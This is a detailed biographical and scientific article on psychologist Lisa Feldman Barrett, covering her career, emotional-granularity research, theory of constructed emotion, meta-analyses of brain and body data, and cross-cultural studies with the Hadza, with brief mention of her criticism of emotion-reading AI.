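# Lisa Feldman Barrett: career, emotion research and entry into debates about AI

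## Education, posts, honours and books

Lisa Feldman Barrett is a Canadian-American psychologist and neuroscientist at Northeastern University in Boston. She studies what emotions are and how the brain produces them, and is best known for arguing that the brain constructs each emotion as it happens rather than triggering it from a built-in circuit. People who discuss AI cite her because companies sell software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, and she is a prominent critic of the science behind it. *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), which Barrett once led, reprints the start of her Wall Street Journal essay about an imagined job applicant who scowls while thinking hard about a question. An AI model labels the scowl as anger, and the interviewers reject the applicant as too quick to anger. The American Civil Liberties Union quoted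 her in an article against emotion-reading products, which APS also excerpted. She also discussed the subject in a talk at Microsoft Research, Czerwinski and Barrett's *Can Machines Perceive Emotion?*. In late November 2026, Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* cited Barrett on why machine learning has not settled a century-old argument about how to classify emotions.

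That argument belongs to affective science, the study of emotion, mood and feeling across psychology, neuroscience and related fields. The simplest thing it studies is affect, or plain feeling. Researchers describe affect by its valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Boredom and panic are both unpleasant, for example, but boredom is low in arousal and panic is high. An angry person and a frightened person may both feel bad and worked up, so affect alone does not separate one emotion from another, and the dispute is about what does.

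In *Many fairy tales about the brain still propagate through our field*, an interview with Sutton (2017), Barrett described what she calls the classical view, which holds that happiness, sadness, fear and several other emotions are part of the brain and body from birth. A scientist who holds this view will ask which brain region contains the circuit for fear. The label covers several theories, including basic emotion theory, and was chosen by an opponent. The constructionist alternative holds that the brain makes each instance of emotion on the spot, using learned concepts to interpret what is happening in the body and the world. On this view, "anger" names a varied collection of events that need not share any one expression, bodily change or brain circuit.

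### Degrees and professorships

Barrett entered the University of Toronto expecting to become a doctor. She told Northeastern Global News, in *From pre-med to psychology pioneer*, that she first took psychology because she needed a science course to replace physics. The psychology professor she did her honours thesis with agreed to recommend her for medical school only if she also applied to a graduate school in psychology. She applied to two, and by the end of the year she no longer wanted to study medicine. She received her BSc in psychology in 1986. *About Lisa Feldman Barrett*, the biography on her Affective Science Lab's website, lists minors in linguistics and anthropology.

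She then trained as a clinical psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, intending to work as a therapist. After she repeatedly failed to replicate published experiments, her dissertation committee rejected her first proposal. Her adviser remarked that it would not have made a very good job talk, the lecture that applicants for academic posts give. Barrett had not known that he saw her as a future professor, and she dates her turn towards a research career to that remark. She completed a clinical internship at the University of Manitoba's medical school in 1992.

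Barrett's *Curriculum Vitae* of September 2021 dates her doctorate to 1992, as does *mind boggling*, the University of Waterloo's profile of her as a former student. The laboratory biography gives 1991. Waterloo awarded the degree and is the best authority on its date, so 1992 should stand. The laboratory biography is also inexact elsewhere, counting five edited books where the CV lists six. Barrett may have finished the work in 1991 and received the degree the following year, but none of the three sources explains the difference.

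Her first post was as an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University, from 1992 to 1996. She then moved to Boston College, again as an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 1999 and a full professor in 2003. In 2010 she moved to Northeastern University as Distinguished Professor of Psychology, and she has been University Distinguished Professor there since 2013. She later added affiliations in engineering and AI there. She told Northeastern Global News that she was drawn to the university partly because it was flexible enough to let people try new things.

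Barrett retrained repeatedly during her career. "It's like I did a Ph.D. every couple of years," she told Northeastern Global News. In 1995, while still at Penn State, she attended a National Science Foundation institute in Buffalo on cardiovascular methods for social psychologists. In 2000 she took an American Psychological Association course in functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. From 2002 a career award from the US National Institute of Mental Health paid for further training in neuroscience. She later turned to philosophy and the history of science.

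### Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard

Alongside these professorships, Barrett has held posts at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) and Harvard Medical School. The posts below are from her 2021 CV, and those without an end date were still current then.

| Institution | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| MGH, Department of Psychiatry | Research appointment | from 2000 |
| Harvard Medical School | Research fellow | 2000–2007 |
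| Harvard Medical School | Lecturer in psychiatry | from 2007 |
| MGH, Department of Radiology | Research appointment | from 2007 |
| MGH, Center for Law, Brain and Behavior | Chief science officer | from 2019 |

None of these was a Harvard professorship. The hospital posts mattered more to her research because they gave her a base at the Martinos Center, MGH's brain-imaging centre. *Lisa Feldman Barrett*, a profile from about 2016 by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a laboratory with one site at Northeastern and another at the hospital.

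It is unclear whether Barrett still holds the Harvard lectureship. The Guggenheim Foundation's page on her listed it in 2019, and a later handbook chapter by Barrett and Lida still gave Harvard Medical School as an affiliation. But her current Northeastern faculty page lists MGH and not Harvard, as do her 2025 APS award citation and a profile in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The About page of her own website still listed appointments at both institutions in 2026. MGH is a Harvard teaching hospital, so people often combine the two names.

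Barrett was a lecturer at Harvard Medical School from 2007 until at least September 2021, but no source gives an end date. She still has her appointments at the hospital. The CV is the better source for titles and dates up to 2021 because only it itemises them. Northeastern's page is the safer guide to her current posts, although short biographies leave out minor ones.

### The laboratory, a journal and two societies

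Barrett's research group is the Interdisciplinary Affective Science Laboratory. For many years she ran it with Karen Quigley, a psychophysiologist who studies how bodily signals such as heart rate relate to mental states. Jordan Theriault, who works on the brain's metabolism, has since become the third director. In October 2026 the lab's staff page listed seven graduate students, one postdoctoral fellow, a filmmaker, and research staff at both Northeastern and MGH. Several former members are now professors, including Kristen Lindquist at Ohio State, Maria Gendron at Yale and Ajay Satpute at UCLA.

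Most of the laboratory's funding has come from American public bodies: the health institutes for ageing, mental health, cancer and child development, the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Institute. The largest grant in Barrett's 2021 CV is for almost $4 million over five years to study successful ageing. The National Institute on Aging had recommended it for funding. Memory and the ageing brain have been a large part of the laboratory's work.

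Barrett founded the journal *Emotion Review* with James Russell, a psychologist at Boston College, and they edited it from 2007 to 2012. A publisher's note to their book *The Psychological Construction of Emotion* confirms the founding editorship. She also founded the Society for Affective Science with the psychologist James Gross and was its president in 2014–2015.

Barrett was president of APS in 2019–2020. As president, she wrote a monthly column in the society's magazine, the *Observer*, publishing nine between September 2019 and May 2020. The first two were "The publications arms race" and "Zombie ideas". Another covered metascience (research on how science itself works), and the last discussed mind, body and illness as the pandemic spread.

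### Honours

In 2007 Barrett won a Director's Pioneer Award from the US National Institutes of Health. The Royal Society of Canada elected her a fellow in 2012, as did the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2018. She received a Guggenheim Fellowship in neuroscience in 2019 and the American Psychological Association's award for distinguished scientific contributions in 2021. In 2025 the Association for Psychological Science (APS) gave her its William James Fellow Award, which recognises a lifetime of contributions to the basic science of psychology. Barrett has said that the APS Mentor Award, which she received in 2018, means the most to her. More than 60 students, former students and younger colleagues worked on the nomination letter, which she remembers being about 40 pages long.

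In September 2016 SPSP credited her with over 27,000 citations and an h-index of 79, meaning that 79 of her papers had at least 79 citations each. Her CV listed an h-index of 119 five years later, and The Transmitter now puts her citations above 100,000. These counts are good evidence of her influence but much weaker evidence that her theory is right, because scientists also cite work they are arguing against.

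Some of the praise for Barrett also deserves less weight. The Guggenheim Foundation and the laboratory biography both report that colleagues call her the deepest thinker on emotion since Darwin. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert used very similar words in his endorsement of her first popular book, *How Emotions Are Made*. Barrett's web page for the book reproduces that endorsement, and the biography's description of the book as "brilliant and original" also matches it.

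### The popular books

*How Emotions Are Made* came out in March 2017. In APS's *Sharing a Shift in Emotion Science*, an interview about the book, Barrett set out four main points:

- An emotion category is like a biological species in Darwin's sense. Its members vary and have no essence in common, so there is no "fingerprint" for fear in the face, body or brain.
- No brain area is dedicated to emotion. Emotions come from general-purpose networks that also produce thoughts and perceptions.
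- The classical view is one evolutionary hypothesis among several, and constructed emotion is another.
- Context matters, in emotion and in science generally. When an experiment fails to replicate, the cause may be an unnoticed difference in conditions.

The last point is the easiest to misuse, because a failed replication can also mean that the first result was a fluke, and Barrett doesn't explain in the interview how to tell the two cases apart.

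Barrett wrote for the general public, aiming her explanations at "the average young adult", and hoped that parents and teenagers, including her own daughter, would use the book. More than 40 test readers, many from outside academia, read drafts. Her husband, an experienced editor, argued with her over wording so often that they made two signs to hold up, one reading "Science" and one reading "Readability".

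Barrett's motive was partly practical, because she had come to think that the classical view was doing harm. In the interview she mentioned airport security training that had wasted $900 million and the billions that Google, Facebook and others were putting into emotion-reading gadgets. She was moved most by the teaching of six standard facial expressions to autistic children. The children learn them in the laboratory, she said, but their social lives outside it do not improve.

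Reviewers mostly liked *How Emotions Are Made*. *Kirkus Reviews* named it one of the best books of 2017, and it was a semi-finalist for the PEN/E. O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award. Barrett chose the praise that appears on her website, so the 2016 *Publishers Weekly* review is a more useful check. Its reviewer found the ideas convincing but the presentation "often slow going", and thought the book would most benefit researchers who already knew the debate, nearly the opposite of the audience Barrett had in mind. The reviewer singled out as startling her suggestion that errors in prediction might cause chronic pain, anxiety and autism, and noted that she admits some of the ideas are speculative.

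*Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020) is a shorter book of essays for readers with no background in the subject, and emotion is no longer the main topic. Barrett argues that the brain's most important job is to run the body, mostly by predicting what it will need, and that brains did not evolve for thinking. She also discusses how other people shape a brain, and how groups of brains create things, such as money and governments, that exist only because people agree on them. A grant of about $50,000 from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the writing. The booksellers Amazon and Barnes & Noble and the magazine *Behavioral Scientist* put the book on their lists of the year's best. By September 2021 it had been translated into more languages than its predecessor.

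A third book does not seem to have appeared yet. In 2019 the Guggenheim Foundation announced *Emotions in Human and Non-Human Animals* as forthcoming from MIT Press. In 2021 Barrett's CV listed it as under contract with a new title, *The evolution and development of affect, motivation and emotion*, and a co-author, Barbara Finlay, who studies how brains evolve and develop. As of July 2026, the Affective Science Lab's *Publications* list includes only one work by the pair, a 2018 article on concepts, goals and survival-related behaviour. That list is not reliable on its own, since it still describes a handbook published in 2016 as "in press", but Barrett's own website, which advertises her books in some thirty languages, does not mention the new book either.

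## Self-report studies, from Waterloo to Boston College

Barrett's research career began with experiments that did not work. As a graduate student at Waterloo, she studied self-esteem using the psychologist Tory Higgins's self-discrepancy theory. The theory predicts that people feel depressed when they fall short of their own ideals and anxious when they fall short of what others think they ought to be. For example, a student who plays the piano badly should feel low if she dreams of being a great pianist, and nervous if her parents expect her to win a prize.

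### Eight failed replications

Barrett meant to repeat this well-known result and then build on it. She tells the story in *The Search for Emotion's "Fingerprints"*, Barnes & Noble's excerpt from *How Emotions Are Made*. She gave a large number of volunteers standard symptom checklists for anxiety and depression, but their answers did not follow the expected pattern. Her attempt to repeat a second published experiment also failed. Each attempt took months, and after three years she had eight failures in a row. She told the University of Waterloo that she lost confidence and considered leaving graduate school.

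When Barrett went back over the data, she noticed that almost all the volunteers had reported feeling both anxious and depressed, or neither. In a 2014 interview with Andrea Scarantino, she said this ruined the experiments because the two sets of scores were so closely correlated. After she allowed for measurement error, neither set had any variation of its own to relate to other measures.

The reasoning depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a scale's scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Error makes two scales look less alike than the things they measure. To correct for it, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Take an invented example, in which an anxiety scale and a depression scale each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.72:

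- The square root of 0.80 × 0.80 is 0.80.
- Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of 0.90.
- Squaring 0.90 gives 0.81, so the scales share 81% of their true variance.

Only 19% of the variance is left to distinguish anxiety from depression. Higgins's theory predicts that one kind of shortfall goes with depression and the other with anxiety. A researcher can't test that prediction with two scales that mostly measure the same thing.

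In the book Barrett calls the first "botched" experiment a genuine discovery and the other seven successful replications of it. That is a little generous. Psychologists already knew that anxiety and depression scales overlap. Barrett herself called the overlap a persistent problem in 1995 and cited several earlier reviews. The overlap also explains why she could not find Higgins's pattern in her own tests, but not why earlier researchers had found it. Her recollections include no sample sizes or correlations for the eight studies, so the better evidence is in the papers that followed.

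### Anxiety, depression and the shape of mood

Barrett published those papers as Lisa Feldman. The first, *Distinguishing Depression and Anxiety in Self-Report* (1993), reanalysed other researchers' data from three non-patient samples and one clinical sample. She used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed set of underlying factors fits the correlations among measures. She concluded that the anxiety and depression scales did not measure separate moods, and that researchers would do better to treat them as measures of general negative mood.

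Lee Anna Clark and David Watson interpreted the overlap differently. In 1991 they had proposed that anxiety and depression share a large component of general distress but that each also has its own symptoms, with bodily tension and arousal fairly specific to anxiety and loss of pleasure specific to depression. *Testing a tripartite model* (1995) describes a test of this proposal in three student samples, one adult sample and one patient sample. If Clark and Watson are right, the overlap is partly due to questionnaires with too many items about distress and too few about the symptoms that differ.

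Barrett also thought arousal was the key factor, but she looked at how much attention people pay to it. *Variations in the Circumplex Structure of Mood* (1995), which she published under the name Feldman, drew partly on her doctoral thesis. A circumplex is a circular map of mood words, with valence (pleasantness) on one axis and arousal on the other. "Nervous" and "sad" are both on the unpleasant side, but "nervous" is higher in arousal.

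Ten Waterloo students rated every pair of 16 mood words for similarity in meaning. Barrett mapped the words so that those rated more similar lay closer together, and they formed a rough circle. Three larger groups of students, at Waterloo, Alberta and Manitoba, then rated how well each of 75 adjectives described their current mood. The map of these ratings was a flattened ellipse. Valence accounted for 53% to 61% of the variance the ratings shared, and arousal for only 22% to 28%. The students knew that "nervous" and "sad" differ in arousal, but they relied less on that difference when describing their own moods.

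Flattening the map also moves anxiety and depression closer together. On a circumplex, the correlation between two words equals the cosine of the angle between them. "Sad" and "nervous" were 62 degrees apart on the map of meanings, which implies a correlation of 0.47. Halving the arousal axis narrows the angle to 33 degrees and raises the implied correlation to 0.84. In the students' mood ratings, the angles were 42, 18 and 15 degrees.

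The same students' answers also yielded scores on three commonly used pairs of anxiety and depression scales. The table gives the correlation within each pair and, in brackets, the correlation corrected for unreliability.

| Pair of scales | Waterloo (72 students) | Alberta (120) | Manitoba (312) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions Questionnaire, anxiety and depression | 0.69 (0.79) | 0.66 (0.75) | 0.74 (0.84) |
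| Profile of Mood States, anxiety and depression | 0.67 (0.76) | 0.63 (0.70) | 0.69 (0.77) |
| PANAS-X, fear and sadness | 0.49 (0.54) | 0.43 (0.51) | 0.57 (0.64) |

Higgins and two colleagues had designed the Emotions Questionnaire to separate anxiety from depression as sharply as possible, but it separated them less than the other questionnaires did. Its corrected correlations imply that the two scales share between 56% and 71% of their true variance. That is a serious problem for anyone testing Higgins's theory, but it still leaves 29% to 44% unshared. The fear and sadness scales share only 26% to 41%, so how much people seem to confuse the two feelings depends a good deal on the questionnaire.

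Barrett acknowledged that the data were correlational and could not show that people give arousal less weight when they rate their moods. She also discussed an objection from the psychologists Andrew Ortony and Gerald Clore that words such as "sleepy" and "aroused" do not name emotions. Including them would guarantee an arousal dimension. Barrett replied that the choice of words could not explain her main result, because the arousal dimension shrank only when people rated their own moods.

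These were group averages. In *Valence Focus and Arousal Focus*, Feldman (1995) followed individuals over time and found that the map's shape differed from person to person. She used "valence focus" for how much people attend to the pleasantness of what they feel, and "arousal focus" for how much they attend to how worked up they are. People with high valence focus and low arousal focus tended to report anxiety whenever they reported depression. For others, the two moods were weakly related or unrelated.

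### Experience sampling and emotional granularity

To study such differences, Barrett needed many reports from each person. Experience sampling collects them by asking people to record their feelings many times during daily life, usually when a device prompts them. Her early studies used paper forms. For *Discrete Emotions or Dimensions?* (Barrett, 1998), 56 Penn State students rated their feelings every morning, afternoon and evening for 90 days, handing in their forms three times a week. Another 16 had dropped out, and Barrett removed five more who admitted filling in over a fifth of their forms from memory.

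A program that prompts people and logs the time of each answer makes that sort of filling-in much harder. Barrett co-developed one called the Experience-Sampling Program (ESP), which the Affective Science Lab describes as freely available to laboratories around the world. Her CV records a National Science Foundation grant of $60,588 to improve it between 2003 and 2005. The method has since moved to phones, and the Interdisciplinary Affective Science Laboratory's *Journal Publications* lists a 2022 dataset on desire, emotion and well-being from an app called Qwantify.

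Repeated ratings let Barrett measure what she came to call emotional granularity, or emotion differentiation: how finely a person distinguishes between feelings. *Unpacking Emotion Differentiation* (Kashdan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with two people whom reporters interviewed on 11 September 2001. One described terrible sadness, then anger because they could do nothing with the sadness. The other said they had maybe felt anger, confusion and fear, and settled on having felt really bad.

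Researchers do not score granularity by counting the emotion words a person knows. In Barrett's early studies the calculation went like this:

1. Each person rates several emotions of the same valence, such as anger, sadness and guilt, on many occasions.
2. For each pair of emotions, the researcher calculates how strongly that person's ratings correlate across the occasions.
3. The researcher averages these correlations, after a standard transformation (Fisher's r-to-z) that makes them suitable for averaging.
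4. A high average means low granularity, because the person's ratings of different emotions rise and fall together.

The index depends on whether two feelings change together, not on whether they ever occur together. In another invented example, someone rates anger at 4, 2, 3 and 1 on four days and sadness at 3, 1, 2 and 0. The correlation is a perfect 1, so the person scores as having no granularity for this pair, despite being angrier than sad every day. Someone else rates anger at 4, 0, 4 and 0 and sadness at 3, 3, 0 and 0. The correlation is zero, even though both feelings were strong on the first day.

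In the 90-day study, the average correlation among sadness, fear, hostility and guilt ranged from 0.16 in one student to 0.89 in another, with a mean of 0.52. Some students used the four sets of words almost interchangeably, while others distinguished them clearly. Barrett suggested that theories of separate emotions might better describe some people's experience, and that theories based on valence and arousal might better describe other people's. She recognised, though, that a high correlation could mean either that a person wasn't telling the feelings apart or that they really had them at the same time. Someone going through a bitter divorce could be angry and sad on the same days and still be able to tell the two feelings apart.

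### Granularity and managing emotions

If granularity is useful, people who have more of it should handle their emotions differently. At Boston College, Barrett, Gross and colleagues tested this with 53 participants in *Knowing what you're feeling and knowing what to do about it* (2001). The participants first reported how much they had used various strategies to change their emotions over the previous two weeks, such as distracting themselves or thinking about the situation differently. They then kept a diary for 14 days, rating the most intense emotional experience of each day. The researchers excluded 28 other participants, mostly for missing diaries or relying on memory.

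People who distinguished more finely between negative emotions reported doing more to regulate them, and the link was stronger in people who felt things intensely. Among people who distinguished less finely, intensity made little difference to regulation. Distinguishing finely between positive emotions had no clear relation to regulation. Barrett and her colleagues had expected this pattern, reasoning that a specific emotion comes with knowledge about its cause and what to do about it, and that people need this knowledge most when they feel bad. They also allowed that practice at managing emotions might instead teach people to tell them apart.

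The study measured how often people tried to regulate their emotions, not whether they succeeded. *Differentiate to regulate* (Kalokerinos, Erbas and colleagues, 2019) reported two experience-sampling studies. One followed 101 first-year students as they received their exam results and collected 6,282 measurements, according to a conference abstract on SASP's website. Granularity had little to do with which strategies the students chose. But among students with low granularity, both the supposedly good strategies and the bad ones were more strongly associated with increased negative emotion. This result is more useful than the one from Boston College because it concerns how people felt when they used a strategy, although it is still a correlation.

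### Whether granularity is a stable trait

In her early papers, Barrett treated granularity mainly as a difference between people, but the evidence on its stability was mixed from the start. In the 90-day study she compared the first 45 days with the last 45. Valence focus was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.74 on two measures. Arousal focus was much less stable, at 0.35 and 0.58. She could not explain the difference, but suggested that attention to arousal might depend on the situation.

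Another reason for doubt came in 2021, when Katie Hoemann, Barrett and Karen Quigley reported that granularity increases during intensive sampling, by an amount that depends on both the method and the person. So asking people about their feelings several times a day can change what a researcher wants to measure. There was a hint of this in the 90-day study, where some students said that taking part had made them more aware of their emotions, although none thought it had changed the words they used. Erbas, Gendron and Fugate included the 2021 paper in their 2022 collection, *The role of emotional granularity in emotional regulation, mental disorders, and well-being*.

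The rise makes it hard to think of granularity as fixed, but granularity could still be a stable trait, since everyone in a group can improve while the most granular people stay ahead. Hoemann, Barrett and four colleagues also published a review in 2021 that treats such differences as a form of expertise. That seems the better description, because people differ, fairly consistently in some respects, in a skill that can grow with use. The Interdisciplinary Affective Science Laboratory's publication list runs to 2026 but has no later paper with "granularity" in its title.

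### What self-reports cannot settle

Barrett says her laboratory tested over 700 Americans in its work on granularity. These studies are good evidence that people use the same emotion words in very different ways when they describe their feelings. It is less clear how much of the variation comes from the feelings and how much from the words. Some psychologists argued that self-reports are mostly evidence about language, because a person who thinks "nervous" and "sad" mean nearly the same thing will give them similar ratings whatever they feel.

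In *Feelings or Words?* (2004), Barrett tested this objection in three studies. In the first, 53 Penn State students judged how similar pairs of emotion words were, rated their feelings three times a day for 60 days, and then judged the words again. If the differences between people were only about language, each student's judgements of the words should have closely matched the pattern in that student's daily ratings. The other two studies added laboratory ratings of feelings, one in response to evocative pictures and the other in response to procedures for inducing emotions. Barrett found some evidence that word meanings played a part, but the results were also consistent with people reporting real differences in what they felt.

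People may misname a feeling even when they really have it. Barrett at first assumed, in line with the classical view, that people with high granularity were better at reading their own internal states, and she wondered whether she could coach others to do this too. To find out, she had to know when someone who reported anxiety was in fact anxious. She needed a measure of emotion that did not depend on the person's own account, and she expected to find it in facial expressions, heart rate and sweating.

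## Studies of the brain, the body and small-scale societies

To find an objective measure of emotion, Barrett reviewed research on facial and bodily movements, brain activity and the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other automatic functions. In the 2014 interview with Scarantino, she said she found no distinctive "fingerprint" for any emotion. Other reviewers had reached the same conclusion every decade or so.

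### Learning to measure bodies and brains

Barrett had trained to treat patients, so she had to learn how to take measurements of the body and brain, starting with courses in cardiovascular methods in 1995 and brain imaging in 2000. Her grants shifted toward neuroscience at about the same time. Her CV lists $75,000 from the National Science Foundation in 2000 for research on emotional granularity from "a neuroscience perspective", and almost $100,000 in 2001 for an imaging study of emotion and working memory. Her 2002 career award from the National Institute of Mental Health, worth $489,000 over five years, was also for work on granularity, so she was continuing to study her earlier question with brain imaging.

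The much larger Pioneer Award provided $3,910,625 between 2007 and 2014 for a project called "Emotions as emergent events constrained by affective and conceptual processes". The project aimed to develop and test the idea that emotions arise when simple feelings combine with learned knowledge, with no need for a separate mechanism for each emotion.

### The emotion paradox and Barrett's answer

In 2006 Barrett described what she called the "emotion paradox": people feel anger, sadness and fear as distinct, and see them as distinct in others, yet a century of research had found no consistent physical marker for any of them. She argued that people's brains create the distinctions by using concepts. Another possibility is that the markers exist but scientists' methods are too crude to detect them.

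She first called this idea the conceptual act model. In *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016) she presented it under its present name as an account of "active inference", meaning that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensations and checks the guesses against what arrives. For an invented example, take a woman whose heart is racing. On one evening she is alone in a dark street and hears footsteps behind her. On another she is at the top of a roller coaster. According to the theory, this is what happens:

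1. Her brain receives signals without direct access to their causes. A racing heart could be due to danger, exercise or coffee, so her brain predicts what is going on from past events that resemble the present one.
2. The prediction includes a plan for her body. In the street, her brain prepares her to run, and her heart speeds up before she takes a step. Meeting the body's needs before they arise is called allostasis.
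3. Her brain also predicts how these changes will feel from the inside. This sensing and modelling of the body is interoception, and it gives rise to affect. She is highly aroused on both evenings, but the feeling is unpleasant in the street and pleasant on the roller coaster.
4. The past events her brain draws on make up a concept, assembled for the occasion. In the street they are other threats, including some she has only read about. She learned to group them as a child, when adults used the word "afraid" for times when she cried, clung or hid.
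5. Her brain compares its predictions with the incoming signals and corrects its errors. The prediction that survives categorizes the signals and becomes her experience. Her racing heart is part of fear in the street and part of excitement on the roller coaster.

According to Barrett, the prediction that gives a person's racing heartbeat its meaning also helps to cause it, so the heart does not race first and get a label afterwards. If the brain categorized the same heartbeat as a symptom of illness, the person might feel dreadful but would have no emotion.

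Barrett compares emotions to money, which also depends on shared agreement. In her view, a rise in blood pressure becomes anger much as a piece of paper becomes money, and both anger and money are real.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects to how much weight Barrett gives interoception. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, and that give an animal goals to act on. For Rolls, the important difference between the two evenings would be that the woman wants to escape the attack but paid to go on the ride. He accepts that the brain regulates the body and predicts its needs, but criticizes Barrett for not basing her theory on rewards and punishers.

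### Brain regions and bodily responses

If each emotion had its own place in the brain, imaging studies should show it. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, including Barrett, pooled 15 years of such studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They tested the most popular claims: that fear depends on the amygdala, disgust on the insula, anger on the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness on the anterior cingulate cortex. To support a claim, the studies would have to show that the region was active consistently when people felt the emotion, and specifically for that emotion.

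The team found little evidence that any emotion met both conditions. The amygdala, which some earlier meta-analyses had found consistently more active in studies of fear, was also active in other emotions. A shared set of regions was active across many emotions, and these regions also take part in mental activity unrelated to emotion.

The results from Lindquist and her colleagues are strong evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region, but much weaker evidence against small, specialised circuits. A scanner measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons, so two neighbouring groups of cells with different functions can look like one active spot. Lindquist and her colleagues also concentrated on single regions, so their results do not rule out patterns spread across the whole brain.

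For the body, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies of autonomic responses in healthy adults. Barrett was a senior author, and the Pioneer Award helped to pay for the work. The team compared two hypotheses:

- On the fingerprint hypothesis, all or most instances of anger share a bodily pattern that sets them apart from fear or sadness. Small differences between instances are noise, as with smudged fingerprints.
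- On the population hypothesis, the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. People may shout, cry or freeze in anger, and each action needs different support from the heart and lungs.

Emotions clearly affected the body. Across the emotion categories, 59.4% of the measures rose on average, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably. For 54% of the average effects, at least 30% of the variation between studies could not be explained by chance. The method of inducing the emotion, such as films or mental imagery, explained little of this variation.

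Medical Xpress' *Scientists disconfirm belief that humans' physiological reaction to emotions are uniform* (2018) reproduced Northeastern's press release, but "disconfirm" is too strong, because Siegel and her colleagues concluded only that the evidence was more consistent with the population hypothesis. Their meta-analysis compares averages from different experiments and does not follow one person through many instances of anger. Variation between studies could reflect real differences between situations, as Barrett thinks, or unrecorded differences between laboratories. The population hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than the fingerprint hypothesis, because it predicts variation but not its amount or kind.

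The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that laboratory emotions may be too weak to produce the fingerprints. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) offers some evidence of patterning even in the laboratory. Healthy older adults watched video clips chosen to evoke five emotions, and certain bodily states occurred more often with some emotions than with others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may have contributed.

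### What classifiers detect

A harder objection for Barrett is that computers can tell emotions apart in brain data. Researchers train a program called a classifier on brain scans labelled "fear", "anger" and so on, and it learns which patterns go with which label. Barrett herself worked on one of these projects, Wager and colleagues' *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), which covered studies with 2,159 participants and found a pattern for each of five emotions. These patterns closely resemble the fingerprints that she says do not exist.

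Barrett had already answered Scarantino. A classifier labels a scan "anger" if it is closer to the anger pattern than to any other, and the scan need not contain the whole pattern. For example, the anger pattern might consist of activity in areas A, B, C and D, and the fear pattern of activity in E, F, G and H. If one angry person activates A and B and another activates C and D, the classifier labels both correctly even though they share no active areas. The anger pattern is a statistical summary that may not occur in full in anyone's brain.

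Barrett is right about how classifiers work. Accurate classification shows that an emotion label carries some information about brain activity, but not that every instance of the emotion shares a core. It doesn't rule out a shared core either, since one could exist in a form that the scans miss.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett, analysed three existing datasets both with and without labels in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). A supervised method learns from labelled examples. An unsupervised method clusters the data by similarity alone, and the researcher then checks whether the clusters match the labels. If fear, happiness and sadness are natural divisions in the data, both methods should find them.

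| Data | Participants | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy by chance | Clusters without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans during imagined scenes of fear, happiness or sadness | 16 | 46.1% | 33.3% | One to three per person |
| Heart and blood-flow measures in daily life | 46 | 47.1% | Lower, by a test with shuffled labels | Number varied by person |
| Ratings of film clips | 853 | 47.0% | 11.1% | Three |

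The classifiers beat chance in every dataset, but the clusters did not consistently match the emotion labels in any of them. The daily-life data also partly answer Levenson's criticism. For 14 days, participants wore heart monitors, and a phone app asked what they were feeling whenever their heart rate changed without any movement to explain it. Participants described real emotions in their own words, and no clear fingerprints emerged.

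Azari and her colleagues offered two explanations and said that they could not tell from their data which was right. The emotion categories may be real, with signals too faint for the unsupervised method to pick out from everything else going on in the brain or body. Or the everyday words may group together instances that differ widely in their biology. In the brain data, the best solution for eight of the 16 people was a single cluster, meaning that the method found no divisions. That result would be expected if there were no categories or if there were too much noise. The method did recover categories that the team had planted in artificial brain data, which supports their use of it.

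The team also pointed out a weakness in studies that pool many experiments, such as the one by Wager and his colleagues. Experimenters tend to induce different emotions in different ways, so a classifier may partly be detecting the method of induction rather than the emotion.

### Emotion perception among the Hadza

All this work relied on English emotion words, and mostly on people who grew up using them. The classical view predicts that people everywhere will recognise the same emotions in the same faces. The best-known support for this came from the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues, who in the late 1960s and early 1970s asked people in small-scale societies to match photographs of faces to emotion words or stories. Barrett and Maria Gendron received about $96,000 from the US Army Research Institute to repeat the test with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still got most of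 their food by hunting and gathering.

In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues reported two experiments carried out at two camps in 2016. In one, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. Twenty-eight of the Hadza called the scowling face angry, but 11 used the same word for the pouting face, nine for the wide-eyed gasp meant to show fear, and seven for the wrinkled nose meant to show disgust. The Hadza also used words for actions, such as looking or laughing, in 49% of their answers, compared with 6% for the Americans.

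Vocabulary may partly explain the low score. Gendron and her colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, so people may have used the word for anger to cover other things. A second experiment avoided this problem by having participants listen to a short story about an emotion and choose between two faces, where guessing would give a score of 50%.

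| What could help people choose | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| One face was pleasant and the other unpleasant | 77% | 87% |
| The faces matched in both valence and arousal | 64% | 87% |

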